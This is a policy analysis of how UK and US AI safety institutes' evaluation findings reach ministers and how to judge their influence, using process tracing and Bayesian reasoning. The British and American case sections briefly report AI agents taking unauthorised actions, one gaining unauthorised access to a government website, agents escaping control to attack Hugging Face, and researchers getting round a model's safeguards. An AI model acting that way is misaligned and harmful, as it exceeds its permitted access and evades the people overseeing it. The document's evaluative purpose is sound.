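There is a good case for the move. CAISI's findings had to pass through a department whose main job is to promote business, and a president is more likely to hear from people who work nearby. Some people who spoke to AP thought CAISI would gain prominence and perhaps money. The money is less certain because Congress sets the budget, but a president who valued the centre could ask for more.

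Critics still fear that the White House will soften findings. The Commerce Department was hardly neutral either, as Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek report showed, so the move would replace one political overseer with another. But Cairncross had already told CAISI to stop publishing. If its officials report to him and outsiders cannot see their work, nobody else will be able to tell when he has overruled them.

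Both sides could be right, because a centre can gain influence while its findings get worse. In the invented example, an institute's test was worth £11m more than the developer's own report. If ministers acted on the test 30% of the time, it would add £3.3m on average. If moving closer to ministers raised that to 80%, but political editing cut the test's advantage to £3m, it would add only £2.4m.

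The arrangement's informality is a separate problem. A formal transfer would put in writing who receives the findings, who may change them and whom Congress should question. Without a written record, Commerce and the White House can each say the other was responsible.

CAISI's role may become even less clear. The companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. After a meeting with the Force in December, the White House said they wanted an independent committee overseeing the checks to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked AP what role government testing would play if companies were also evaluating themselves and hiring their own evaluators.

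### Why leaders who hear a warning may still not act

Better routes to decision-makers would not solve everything. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts examined why governments had been caught out by events such as the attack on Pearl Harbor. He concluded that the leaders who received the analysts' work had most often made the crucial mistake. Analysts had made it occasionally, and the people who collected the information had seldom made it.

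Betts thought these leaders were no more foolish than most, but they were busy and already had a policy based on beliefs about the world. The evidence before a disaster is nearly always ambiguous, so a leader can interpret it to fit those beliefs without being obviously unreasonable. Analysts who are honest about the ambiguity hedge their reports, which lets the leader keep his beliefs. For example, a president convinced that the main danger in AI is losing to China will notice a report that Chinese models are behind, and may take less interest in the same tests' results for American ones.

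A more sensitive warning system gives more false alarms and people stop listening to it, so sounding the alarm more readily doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, the test is fairly good, but one alarm in three is still false, so after three alarms there is about a 70% chance that at least one was false. If the institute lowered its threshold so that it caught 95% of real changes but gave false alarms 40% of the time, most of its alarms would be false. The test's value would then fall from £20m to £12.5m, even if ministers kept listening.

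Betts was similarly doubtful about other remedies. A government can appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues soon learn to discount a person whose job is to disagree. Planning for the worst case is expensive and may provoke the enemy it is meant to guard against. He thought reforms could help a little, but some failures were inevitable.

Betts's argument needs some adjustment for AI. He was writing mainly about surprise attacks, where an enemy hides its plans. An institute, by contrast, can run the same test again and show a sceptical minister the result. Studies of disasters also leave out the many warnings that leaders heeded, since those rarely become famous. But repeating a test only removes doubt about what the model can do. The minister still has to guess whether anyone will use the model against his country, and that question is as ambiguous as the ones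 Betts studied.

### Signs that the channel is failing

Lateness is the easiest sign to check if somebody records when testers finished and when each recipient heard about the finding. Publication dates alone can mislead, since officials may have had a draft weeks earlier or may have read the report on the same day as everyone else.

Hedging is harder to judge, because some of it is honest. UK AISI had good reason to say it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Hedging would be more suspicious if the testers' draft gave a number and the version that reached ministers said only that risks "may" exist. An auditor could find such a change by comparing the two versions, without publishing either.

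A third sign is that no reply is recorded. A minister who writes back "we considered this and decided to do nothing" has at least shown that he received the finding. If the file contains a warning and no answer, nobody can tell whether the minister rejected it, forgot it or never saw it. Britain's reliance on trusted advisers makes this a risk even when the advisers are excellent.

The last sign is that only results that suit the government are published. For CAISI, a good test would be a finding that a Chinese model had caught up with the best American ones, or that an American model had done badly on safety. If officials published the first finding promptly, that would be good evidence that they weren't choosing what to release based on the result. They seem less likely to release the second, since the administration has published nothing like it since the June halt.

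## How to show that a finding changed a decision

A minister may receive a finding in time, understand it and do what it recommends without the finding having made any difference. The department may already have settled the matter, or the minister may have been reacting to a newspaper story. Critics face the same difficulty when a government seemed to do nothing after a warning, because it may have acted quietly.

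### Three ways to use a finding

In 1979 the American scholar Carol Weiss described seven meanings of the "use" of research. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) credits her, Sandra Nutley and Huw Davies with a simpler division into three. A finding can change a choice (instrumental use), change how officials think about a problem (conceptual use), or help officials justify a choice they have already made (tactical use).

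Suppose an institute tells a department that a new model can take over a poorly defended network. If the department had planned to replace its old servers next year and replaces them this month instead, the finding has changed a decision. If it keeps to its timetable but starts asking every supplier who watches for intruders at night, the finding has changed how its officials think. If it had already ordered the servers and only mentions the finding in its press release, the finding did not affect the decision.

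To show that a finding changed a decision, an investigator needs a dated record that officials had a different plan before they received the finding, and preferably a stated reason for the change. If the finding changed how officials think, the evidence appears more slowly, in the questions they ask and in papers they write on other subjects months later. The best evidence that officials cited a finding only to support a decision they had already made is a draft from before the finding that contains the same decision. It also helps to ask whether officials would have made the same decision, such as buying servers, if the institute had found no problem.

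The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* describes a study that found 6,684 uses of research in 786 congressional documents on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. The researchers classed 68% of the uses as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical. These figures count mentions in public documents, so the 13% is not the share of findings that changed a decision. The categories also overlap, since 73% of the conceptual uses were attempts to persuade other policymakers.

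The researchers inferred conceptual use when a document gave its evidence before its conclusion, and suspected tactical use when the conclusion came first. The order is a weak sign in advice to ministers, because a good memo to a busy person often opens with its recommendation, regardless of how the writer reached it.

Weiss thought that research rarely affected decisions directly. According to AcaWiki's summary of her paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the findings must be clear, reach the responsible people while they are still deciding, and not offend strong political interests. The decisions that studies did affect directly were usually "relatively low-level". An investigator should therefore look at minor choices, such as which software a department allows on its computers, as well as at new laws. Weiss may be too pessimistic a guide to the institutes' work, because she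 was writing about social science, and a hacking test gives a clearer answer than most studies of poverty do. But a clear answer can still come too late or be politically unwelcome.

Weiss had argued two years earlier that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line quoted approvingly by Carrie Conaway, who has worked on connecting research with policy. If officials use the institutes' findings in this way, a search for changed decisions will miss much of the institutes' influence. Some of that influence may be bad. Weiss warned that wrong or sensational ideas can spread through government in the same way as sound ones. An official who remembers only that Chinese models are "eight months behind" may rely on that figure long after it is out of date.

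### What exactly the finding is supposed to have changed

To show that a finding changed a decision, an investigator has to name the decision, the person who made it and the date. The claim that an institute "informed the government's approach to cyber security" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that on 20 May a minister approved £50m to harden public networks and would not have done so that month without the institute's briefing. The date matters because a finding can change only the timing of a decision. Bringing a repair forward by three months could be valuable if attackers are about to get a better model.

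Next, the investigator establishes what the government planned to do before it received the finding. Budget requests, draft speeches and invitations to tender are better evidence of this than interviews, because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it. Institute staff also have an interest in remembering that they were influential, and a minister may prefer to remember the idea as his own.

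Something other than the institute's finding may have caused the decision. The developer may have announced the danger itself, as Anthropic did six days before UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview. Newspapers may have frightened the public, an intelligence agency may have reported that criminals were already using the model, or a company that sells security software may have lobbied for the programme. An attack on a hospital could have had more influence than all of these. The investigator needs to look as hard for evidence of each rival cause as for evidence of the institute's influence, or the institute will get the credit by default.

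These causes often work together. In a 2019 addendum to his guide to the subject, the political scientist David Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. This makes it difficult to assign credit, even when everything that happened is known. Suppose a minister will act only if the developer and the institute both report the danger. Each report then makes the difference, and giving each full credit would count the same benefit twice. Now suppose the minister reads and believes both reports, but either alone would have been enough. Neither report then makes the difference, because the minister would have acted on the other one anyway.

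That last result is right for someone deciding whether to pay for an institute, because the government could have managed without one on that occasion. The institute might still be worth having in case a developer keeps quiet next time, but that would have to be argued on grounds other than the minister's decision.

Another possible cause of the decision may itself include the institute's work, as Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview may have done. If so, an investigator who treats them as entirely separate causes will give the institute too little credit.

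Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the finding. Sometimes it can be compared with a similar department that saw the same headlines but missed the briefing. If only the briefed department changed its plans, that is evidence that the finding influenced them, though the two departments may have differed in other ways, such as their remaining budgets. Usually there is no such department, and the evidence has to come from the case itself.

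### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), part of the UK Government's official guidance on evaluation, recommends it where no comparison is available. It cites an evaluation in Ghana that used the method to test whether a health campaign had influenced government policy, the same kind of claim that the institutes' defenders make.

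In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts process-tracing tests by whether failing one rules out an explanation and whether passing one is enough to confirm it. He illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer dies from a blow to the head.

A "hoop test" can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm it. The simplest one for an institute is whether the finding came before the decision. If a minister approved funding on 3 May and the institute did not send out the finding until 10 May, the finding did not cause the approval. If it arrived on 1 May, it might have. Collier advises starting with a timeline, which can settle some claims before anyone has to interpret a document.

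Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim, but not finding one is much weaker evidence against it. In "Silver Blaze", somebody hid opium in a stable boy's curry, and only a member of the trainer's household could have put it there, so the plot must have begun in that household. The equivalent in government would be a minute recording that the minister had intended to wait but changed his mind because of the institute's unpublished result. Such a minute might not exist even if the result did change his mind, because officials don't write everything down.

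Most clues are only "straws in the wind", which make an explanation slightly more or less likely. For example, a minister who asks to meet the institute's director the week after a briefing may have taken the finding seriously, or may want publicity.

A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose a minister wrote, before a model was tested, that he would approve the programme only if the model took over the network. He then approved the programme an hour after hearing that the model had done so, with no other news in between. It would be hard to explain that approval without the finding. Collier says that single tests of this strength are rare in social science, but that several weaker tests together can also establish one explanation and rule out the rest. Sherlock Holmes, for example, rules out two human suspects and concludes from several smaller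 clues that the horse kicked its trainer.

The same clue can be strong or weak depending on what else the investigator knows. The trainer in the Holmes story was carrying a surgical knife, but this proves he meant to harm the horse only if trainers very rarely carry such knives. If a ministerial paper and an institute's report both use the phrase "step change", that is weak evidence that the paper drew on the report, because civil servants use the phrase constantly. An unpublished figure from a private briefing is stronger evidence, since it shows that whoever wrote the paper had seen the briefing or heard about it, but it doesn't show that the briefing changed the decision.

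A finding's side effects can also help show that it changed a decision, even if they played no part in the decision itself. If a finding really alarmed a minister, he probably did other things too, such as ordering a check of his own department's systems or asking the institute to repeat the test. If he did none of these things, it is less likely that the finding drove his decision.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

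Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far each clue should move us. Let H be the claim that the finding made the difference and E be a piece of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigator starts by thinking it 30% likely that an institute's finding made the difference to a decision. The minister then cites the finding in a speech. The investigator thinks a citation was 90% likely if the finding made the difference and 60% likely if it didn't, because ministers often cite scientists who agree with them. The investigator should now think it 39% likely that the finding made the difference, from (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3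 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6).

The investigator then obtains the department's files. The table shows two documents they might contain. The last two rows each start from the 39% that followed the citation.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Likely if the finding made the difference | Likely if it didn't | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public citation | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Minute recording a change of plan after the briefing | 40% | 2% | 93% |
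| Earlier draft with the same recommendation | 10% | 50% | 11% |

The investigator had thought such a minute probably didn't exist, but it is still strong evidence because it is 20 times as likely to exist if the finding made the difference as if it didn't. A citation is only one and a half times as likely. The minute alone would have raised the probability that the finding made the difference from 30% to 90%, so the speech added very little.

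If a full search of the files turned up no minute, the probability would fall from 39% to 28%. This fall is modest compared with the rise the minute would have caused, as we would expect of a smoking gun.

The starting figure is a guess, but strong evidence makes it less important. Two people who started at 10% and 50% would still be far apart after seeing the citation, at 14% and 60%. After also seeing the minute, they would be at 77% and 97%. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) treats such probabilities as rational degrees of belief given limited information, so people with different information can reasonably start from different figures.

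The 2% figure is more doubtful, because it is right only if officials almost never record a change of plan that the finding did not cause. If the person who took the minutes wanted to please the institute, or the minister wanted a scientific excuse on file for a decision he had made for other reasons, 10% might be more realistic. The minute would then raise the probability only to 72%. The Magenta Book annex similarly warns that the method is only as good as its probabilities, and that the formulas can make the conclusions harder to follow. Stating the numbers is still useful because critics can see which assumption to challenge.

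Process tracing also does not measure how large an effect was. Even if there is a 93% chance that a finding changed a decision, the change could have saved £100m or almost nothing.

### Why a citation proves little

Politicians cite an institute's findings because the institute has authority, which is as useful for defending an old decision as for announcing a new one. If ten decisions each came with one public citation and no other evidence, then by the invented figures the institute would have changed about four of them. A report that listed all ten as examples of the institute's influence would make that influence look more than twice as large as it was.

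Repeated citations make the error worse if an investigator treats them as independent. Five citations counted this way would appear to raise the probability from 30% to 76%. But if the minister used the same paragraph in five speeches, the citations amount to one piece of evidence that his office liked it.

On these figures, the lack of a citation would be more informative than its presence, lowering the probability from 30% to 10%. This inference works only for decisions that ministers explain in public. An agency that quietly repairs a weak network would have no reason to mention the finding, so the lack of a citation would not change the probability.

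Some officials act on a finding without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without realising that research supports it. Similarly, a council might change its security settings because of national guidance that rested on an institute's tests, even though its managers had never heard of the institute. Interviewing the managers wouldn't reveal the institute's influence, so an investigator has to trace the guidance back to its sources.

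### When the finding's effect is that nothing happens

In the earlier invented example of a network-hardening programme, most of the institute's value came from sparing the government unnecessary work. An institute may therefore have its largest effect when ministers drop a plan. Such decisions leave few public traces because governments rarely announce that a danger was smaller than feared and that they won't be spending the money.

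When a government does nothing after an institute reports that a risk is low, its inaction is evidence that the report changed a decision only if we know the government was about to act. A cancelled tender or a withdrawn budget request shows that there was a plan to abandon. Without such evidence, an investigator can't tell whether the finding stopped a programme or confirmed an existing plan to do nothing. A finding that stopped a programme did change a decision, but it may have changed it for the worse if the finding was wrong.

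Critics who claim that a finding had no effect also need evidence of how officials responded to it. If an institute warned a government and no new policy followed, officials may have ignored the warning, decided that the remedy cost too much, or fixed the problem without telling anyone.

### What secrecy hides

When a warning to an agency is kept secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency ignored it or used it to close a dangerous gap in its network.

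Suppose that outsiders in the invented example have only a one in ten chance of seeing the minute, even if it exists. Their failure to find it should lower the probability that the finding changed the decision from 39% to 38%, whereas a full search that found nothing would lower it to 28%. The lack of public proof is therefore only weak evidence against an institute's influence, but secrecy is no reason to assume that the proof exists.

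Leaks can distort the record in the same way as selective publication, because a source can describe only the warnings that officials heeded or only those they ignored, depending on whether the source is friendly or hostile.

### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful record is a note the decision-maker writes just before the briefing, stating what he plans to do, how likely he thinks the danger is, and what result would change his mind. He would answer the same questions again right after the briefing. In the hardening example, he might first write that the department does not plan to pay for the programme, puts the chance of a real change in attackers' abilities at 20%, and would pay if that chance rose above 25%.

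An official who writes a note before the briefing has already seen the developer's announcement and the morning's newspapers, so his first answers reflect their influence. If he writes the second note an hour later, after the briefing, other causes have had little time to act, and the briefing is the most likely reason for any change in his answers.

The two probabilities also help to distinguish a change in the official's thinking from a change in the department's decision. Suppose his estimate rises from 20% to 67% but the department still doesn't pay. Then the institute has persuaded him, but something else, perhaps the Treasury, has prevented the payment. If his estimate stays at 20%, he either didn't believe the finding or already knew it. The institute could ask him which it was to learn whether it needed better evidence or better explanations.

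Such notes miss effects that take months to appear, and an official could exaggerate his change of mind out of politeness. He may also refuse to write down a probability that could embarrass him after a disaster. An auditor could keep the notes sealed for a fixed period, and the department could publish a cryptographic hash of each one to prove later that nobody had altered it. Anthropic did this with its unpublished reports of software flaws. Officials would probably tolerate this procedure for a few major warnings a year but not for every routine report.

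A log of replies would cover the rest by recording who received each warning, when, what they did and why. "We were already doing this" should be one of the permitted answers, because without it officials will tend to record every action they took after a warning as a response to it. *Measuring Evidence Uptake*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, argues that sorting evidence into "impact" and "no impact" is too crude, and proposes tagging each mention by the kind of use. The log could do this with a few categories, such as a changed plan, a confirmed plan, a new question or no use.

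Outsiders would eventually have to see these records. Auditors or a parliamentary committee with access to secret material could read them once agencies had fixed the weaknesses. These reviewers should choose which warnings to examine, at random if there are many, because an institute that picks its own cases will pick successes. The UK Government's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* makes nine recommendations for openness at every stage of an evaluation, from planning to reporting, in proportion to the work.

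The Magenta Book annex also describes contribution tracing, a procedure that would suit such an audit. Participants first hold a "trial" to agree what evidence would prove or disprove the claim, and "critical friends" argue for other explanations. An institute's critical friends could include the developer and a finance ministry official. If everyone agrees beforehand that an earlier draft with the same recommendation would count heavily against the institute's claim, its supporters can't easily dismiss such a draft if one turns up.

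After a few dozen such audits, investigators could replace some of the invented probabilities with estimates based on the audits. If ministers had publicly cited the institute in 18 of the 20 decisions that its findings changed, and in 12 of the 20 that its findings didn't change, the invented 90% and 60% probabilities of a citation would be about right.

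## British decisions after the institute's findings

On 15 April 2026, two British ministers relied on UK AISI's work in an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyberattacks. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI had published its evaluation of the model on 13 April, early enough to have prompted the letter. But other warnings came out in the same few days, and ministers had been giving firms similar advice since the previous autumn.

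### What the April letter took from the institute

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote the letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They made two claims on the institute's authority. The first, that Mythos was substantially better at hacking than any model UK AISI had assessed before, is a fair account of the evaluation. The second was that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

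The second claim is looser, because UK AISI had measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, not their capabilities in general. In May it was still giving its February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, task length grows about sixfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months. The ministers may have seen a newer figure that took account of Mythos Preview, but they didn't say so.

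They told firms to use "the same cyber hygiene measures" against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. Most of this advice dated from October 2025, when ministers including the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, wrote to the heads of the FTSE 350, Britain's largest listed companies. Bloomberg Government's *UK Warns CEOs of Cyber Threat After 50% Spike in Big Attacks* (2025) linked that letter to attacks on companies such as Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer. The next table compares the advice in the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security to leading UK companies* (2025), the April letter and a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge that the government launched in July 2026. Early Warning is a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to possible attacks, and Cyber Essentials is a certificate of basic security.

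| Subject | Letter of October 2025 | Letter of April 2026 | Pledge of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Make cyber risk a priority, using a government code of practice | Discuss it at the next meeting, use the code and rehearse an attack | Implement the code and train every board member |
| Early Warning | Sign up | Sign up and follow NCSC advice | Sign up |
| Cyber Essentials | Require it of suppliers | Get certified and extend the requirements to suppliers | Require it of suppliers according to risk |

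The April letter repeated the old advice to a wider audience, every business in the country, and gave a new reason to hurry. Repeating the advice was sensible, since the NCSC's annual review found seven months later that most successful attacks still exploited known flaws, weak passwords and people's trust, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

It is harder to tell whether ministers would have written without the evaluation. Their letter mentions Anthropic's announcement before it mentions UK AISI. It also cites an announcement OpenAI made the night before, so someone was still revising the text then, though this doesn't show when ministers decided to write. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a similar warning in the Financial Times at the same time. A week later,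 at the NCSC's annual conference, Jarvis announced plans for the pledge. The pledge closely resembles the October letter, which suggests that ministers were continuing a campaign that had begun before Mythos.

The government's response to earlier findings is further evidence that the institute's work was not enough by itself. When UK AISI published its trends report in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Neither that report nor the faster estimate of February appears to have prompted a public letter to business about AI, but ministers wrote one eight days after Anthropic's announcement. But the December and February findings were less alarming than April's, so this comparison doesn't prove that the announcement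 alone would have been enough.

Some evidence suggests that the institute's work changed how officials saw the problem. In April they presented traditional precautions as the answer. In May, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government renews calls to sign Cyber Resilience Pledge*, the government highlighted UK AISI's research and warned that traditional protections alone were no longer enough. But in the same announcement it promoted a pledge made up of those protections.

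The institute probably changed how urgent ministers thought the danger was. It also let them describe the danger in their letter on the government's own authority instead of repeating a company's claims about its product. It did not change their advice, and it is not known whether the institute changed their decision to write the letter.

### Whether firms acted on the letter

More than 60 businesses had signed the pledge when it launched on 7 July, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Businesses across Britain sign up to Cyber Resilience Pledge*. Even if all of them were in the FTSE 350, about five in six companies in that index would not have signed. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) points out that nothing enforces the pledge and that Jaguar Land Rover had not signed. Marks & Spencer had, but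 it had already lost weeks of online orders to hackers, which was reason enough to take security seriously without a letter about an AI model.

The NCSC's annual figures are more encouraging. techUK reports that enrolment in Early Warning rose by 52% and Cyber Essentials certifications by almost 20%. The letter recommended both services, but so had the October 2025 letter, and firms had also read about the attacks on well-known companies. A monthly count of enrolments would help, because a jump in late April would suggest that month's events had an effect. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the ministers' letter from that of Horne's warning or the news about Mythos.

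The NCSC's count of nationally significant attacks fell from 204 in one annual review to 80 in the next, though it may not have counted them in the same way. Better defences might explain the fall, but attackers could also have chosen other targets. Firms took more of the steps requested in the letter, but there is no public evidence that they did so because of the letter, let alone because of the evaluation behind it.

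### Repairing the government's own software

On 12 October, Narayan announced several measures to protect Britain from AI-driven attacks and from AI agents that go out of control. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, said the measures included a task force to protect government systems. The written statement in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) instead describes an "urgent extension" of an existing programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. The only taskforce in the statement is the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which deals with AI policy more widely.

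The programme began with two pilots, which found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to scan software whose source code was already public. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. Officials already knew about some of the weaknesses. One that they fixed would have let an outsider who posted a comment containing hidden code run programs on a machine used to build a key government service.

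The centre cited UK AISI's evaluations as evidence that models were improving quickly, and UK AISI specialists worked closely with the centre on the pilot. The centre also said the pilot had confirmed UK AISI research showing that many models are about equally good at scanning code if people set them up well. A department can therefore use a cheaper model, or switch to another if a foreign government cuts off access to the best one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* said it was unclear how the American block on Anthropic's models in June would affect the British scheme.

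Officials might have done much of this without the institute. The centre presented the pilot as part of the Government Cyber Action Plan, which dates from January, before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had also been using the method on their own software since April. In October, Narayan credited the pilots to the Government Cyber Unit and did not mention UK AISI in that passage.

Still, the pilots probably did change a decision, because they showed that the method worked cheaply on real government code before ministers extended it. The institute deserves some of the credit, though how much is not known. Its staff seem to have helped more directly here than with the April letter, by working on the repairs. The total of 1,352 is a poor measure of the benefit because it mixes critical weaknesses with minor ones, and the centre warns that the number of findings is not what matters.

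In his speech that day, reported by ANI, Narayan also said that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time taken to repair weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Nothing in ANI's report indicates that the institute was involved.

### Preparing for agents that go out of control

The government also said it was working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. UK AISI is helping to draw up the plans, along with the NCSC and the digital department. The institute had useful experience because its own agents had taken unauthorised actions in July.

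In his speech, Narayan illustrated the danger with an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending had gained unauthorised access to information on a government website. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Either incident could have persuaded ministers to prepare, even without UK AISI's tests. The institute may influence what the plans eventually contain, but it is not known whether it influenced the decision to draw them up.

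The budget at the end of October included some money for these plans. There was £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit and £70m for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). UK AISI's extra £120m is spread over four years, or £30m a year. If that comes on top of existing funding, it will raise the institute's annual budget by nearly half.

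Ministers outlined the package on 24 October. Two days earlier, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times. This probably happened too late to influence a budget due on 28 October, but the summer's incidents came early enough to do so. The extra money shows that ministers value the institute, but not that any particular finding changed their spending plans.

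### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill updates Britain's security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and it was already in the House of Lords when Narayan spoke. He said the government was considering how to strengthen it against AI risks, perhaps by having organisations report near misses. Polo, the Ada Lovelace Institute critic, told ITPro that any duty to report incidents might fall on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not on AI companies.

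The government moved faster than his cautious wording suggested. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

Commentators disagree about how much power this would give the government. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If so, Britain would gain some of the authority that UK AISI lacks. Miller describes a narrower power in *Cyber security*, to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister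 said he might have to write to her. Miller also says companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His company monitors its own agents and has found them misbehaving, which gives him relevant experience but perhaps also a commercial interest in stricter rules.

Miller says the attack on Hugging Face is widely seen as the reason for the new clause. That is plausible, since the clause seems to cover just such an event, a major attack by agents that had escaped their developer's control. In his statement, Narayan praised UK AISI's work in general but did not attribute the changes to any of its findings. The institute was still testing Gemini 4 Argon on the day the proposals were announced, so those tests are unlikely to have shaped them. The institute's influence on the bill is therefore unknown, and the attack is the better explanation for the new clause.

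### The December test and the NCSC's warning

UK AISI's findings are more likely to have prompted a public warning in December. On 1 December, it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better security than the one Mythos Preview had taken over in April. This time the testers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

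The network again had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. A misconfigured router also gave the attackers a better starting position than the testers had intended. In a companion post, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged the test's main limits. He wrote that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he urged British organisations to reconsider their risks.

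Haigh said organisations should fix weaknesses within hours, not days, and disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor properly. He said none of this advice was new but that it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The test almost certainly changed when the NCSC issued this warning and what evidence it included, because Haigh was responding to results that no developer or newspaper could have given him. The NCSC had also helped review the network's security design, so it knew what a successful attack would mean. However, it had been warning about AI all year and would probably have continued without this test. It is too early to know whether any organisation has followed the advice.

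The warning also came late for one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by September with its filters on. Officials may have heard the results privately before December, but businesses could not read them until at least two months after the release.

### The plan that did not appear

In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". The plan would set out how Britain would defend its wider economy and when it would take each step. It was originally due by the end of 2025. Ministers nearly published it in July but postponed it when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. They then missed a target of mid-November. On 26 November, Martin reported that officials were aiming for 9 December, nearly eight months after the letter.

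The government had UK AISI's finding and had told every business in the country that it was urgent. Publishing a plan did not require any power over AI developers. In November a House of Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks.

Officials say they have done a lot of work in the meantime, and the software pilots and the budget support that claim. The plan was already late before anyone had tested Mythos, so the institute's finding did not cause the delay, but it didn't speed up the plan either. The bill has moved slowly too. Officials had completed its core provisions by 2022, and Martin reports that nobody now expects enforcement before 2028. Ministers have said that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would have quadrupled between the April letter and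 the plan's new publication date.

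## American decisions after the centre's findings

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, restricted two of Anthropic's models so tightly that the company withdrew them for all users. CAISI has no power to block a model, but its parent department did so through export controls, the laws that govern which sensitive goods and technologies may go abroad. Unusually, the officials who might have listened to CAISI also had power over a model's release.

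### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

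| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter requiring a licence for any foreign user |
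| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 15 June | Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, holds technical meetings with Anthropic and officials |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets certain organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for all of them. Trump personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026), and put Lutnick in charge of it.

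CAISI's findings by then are harder to establish. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. It does not say which American agency took part. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

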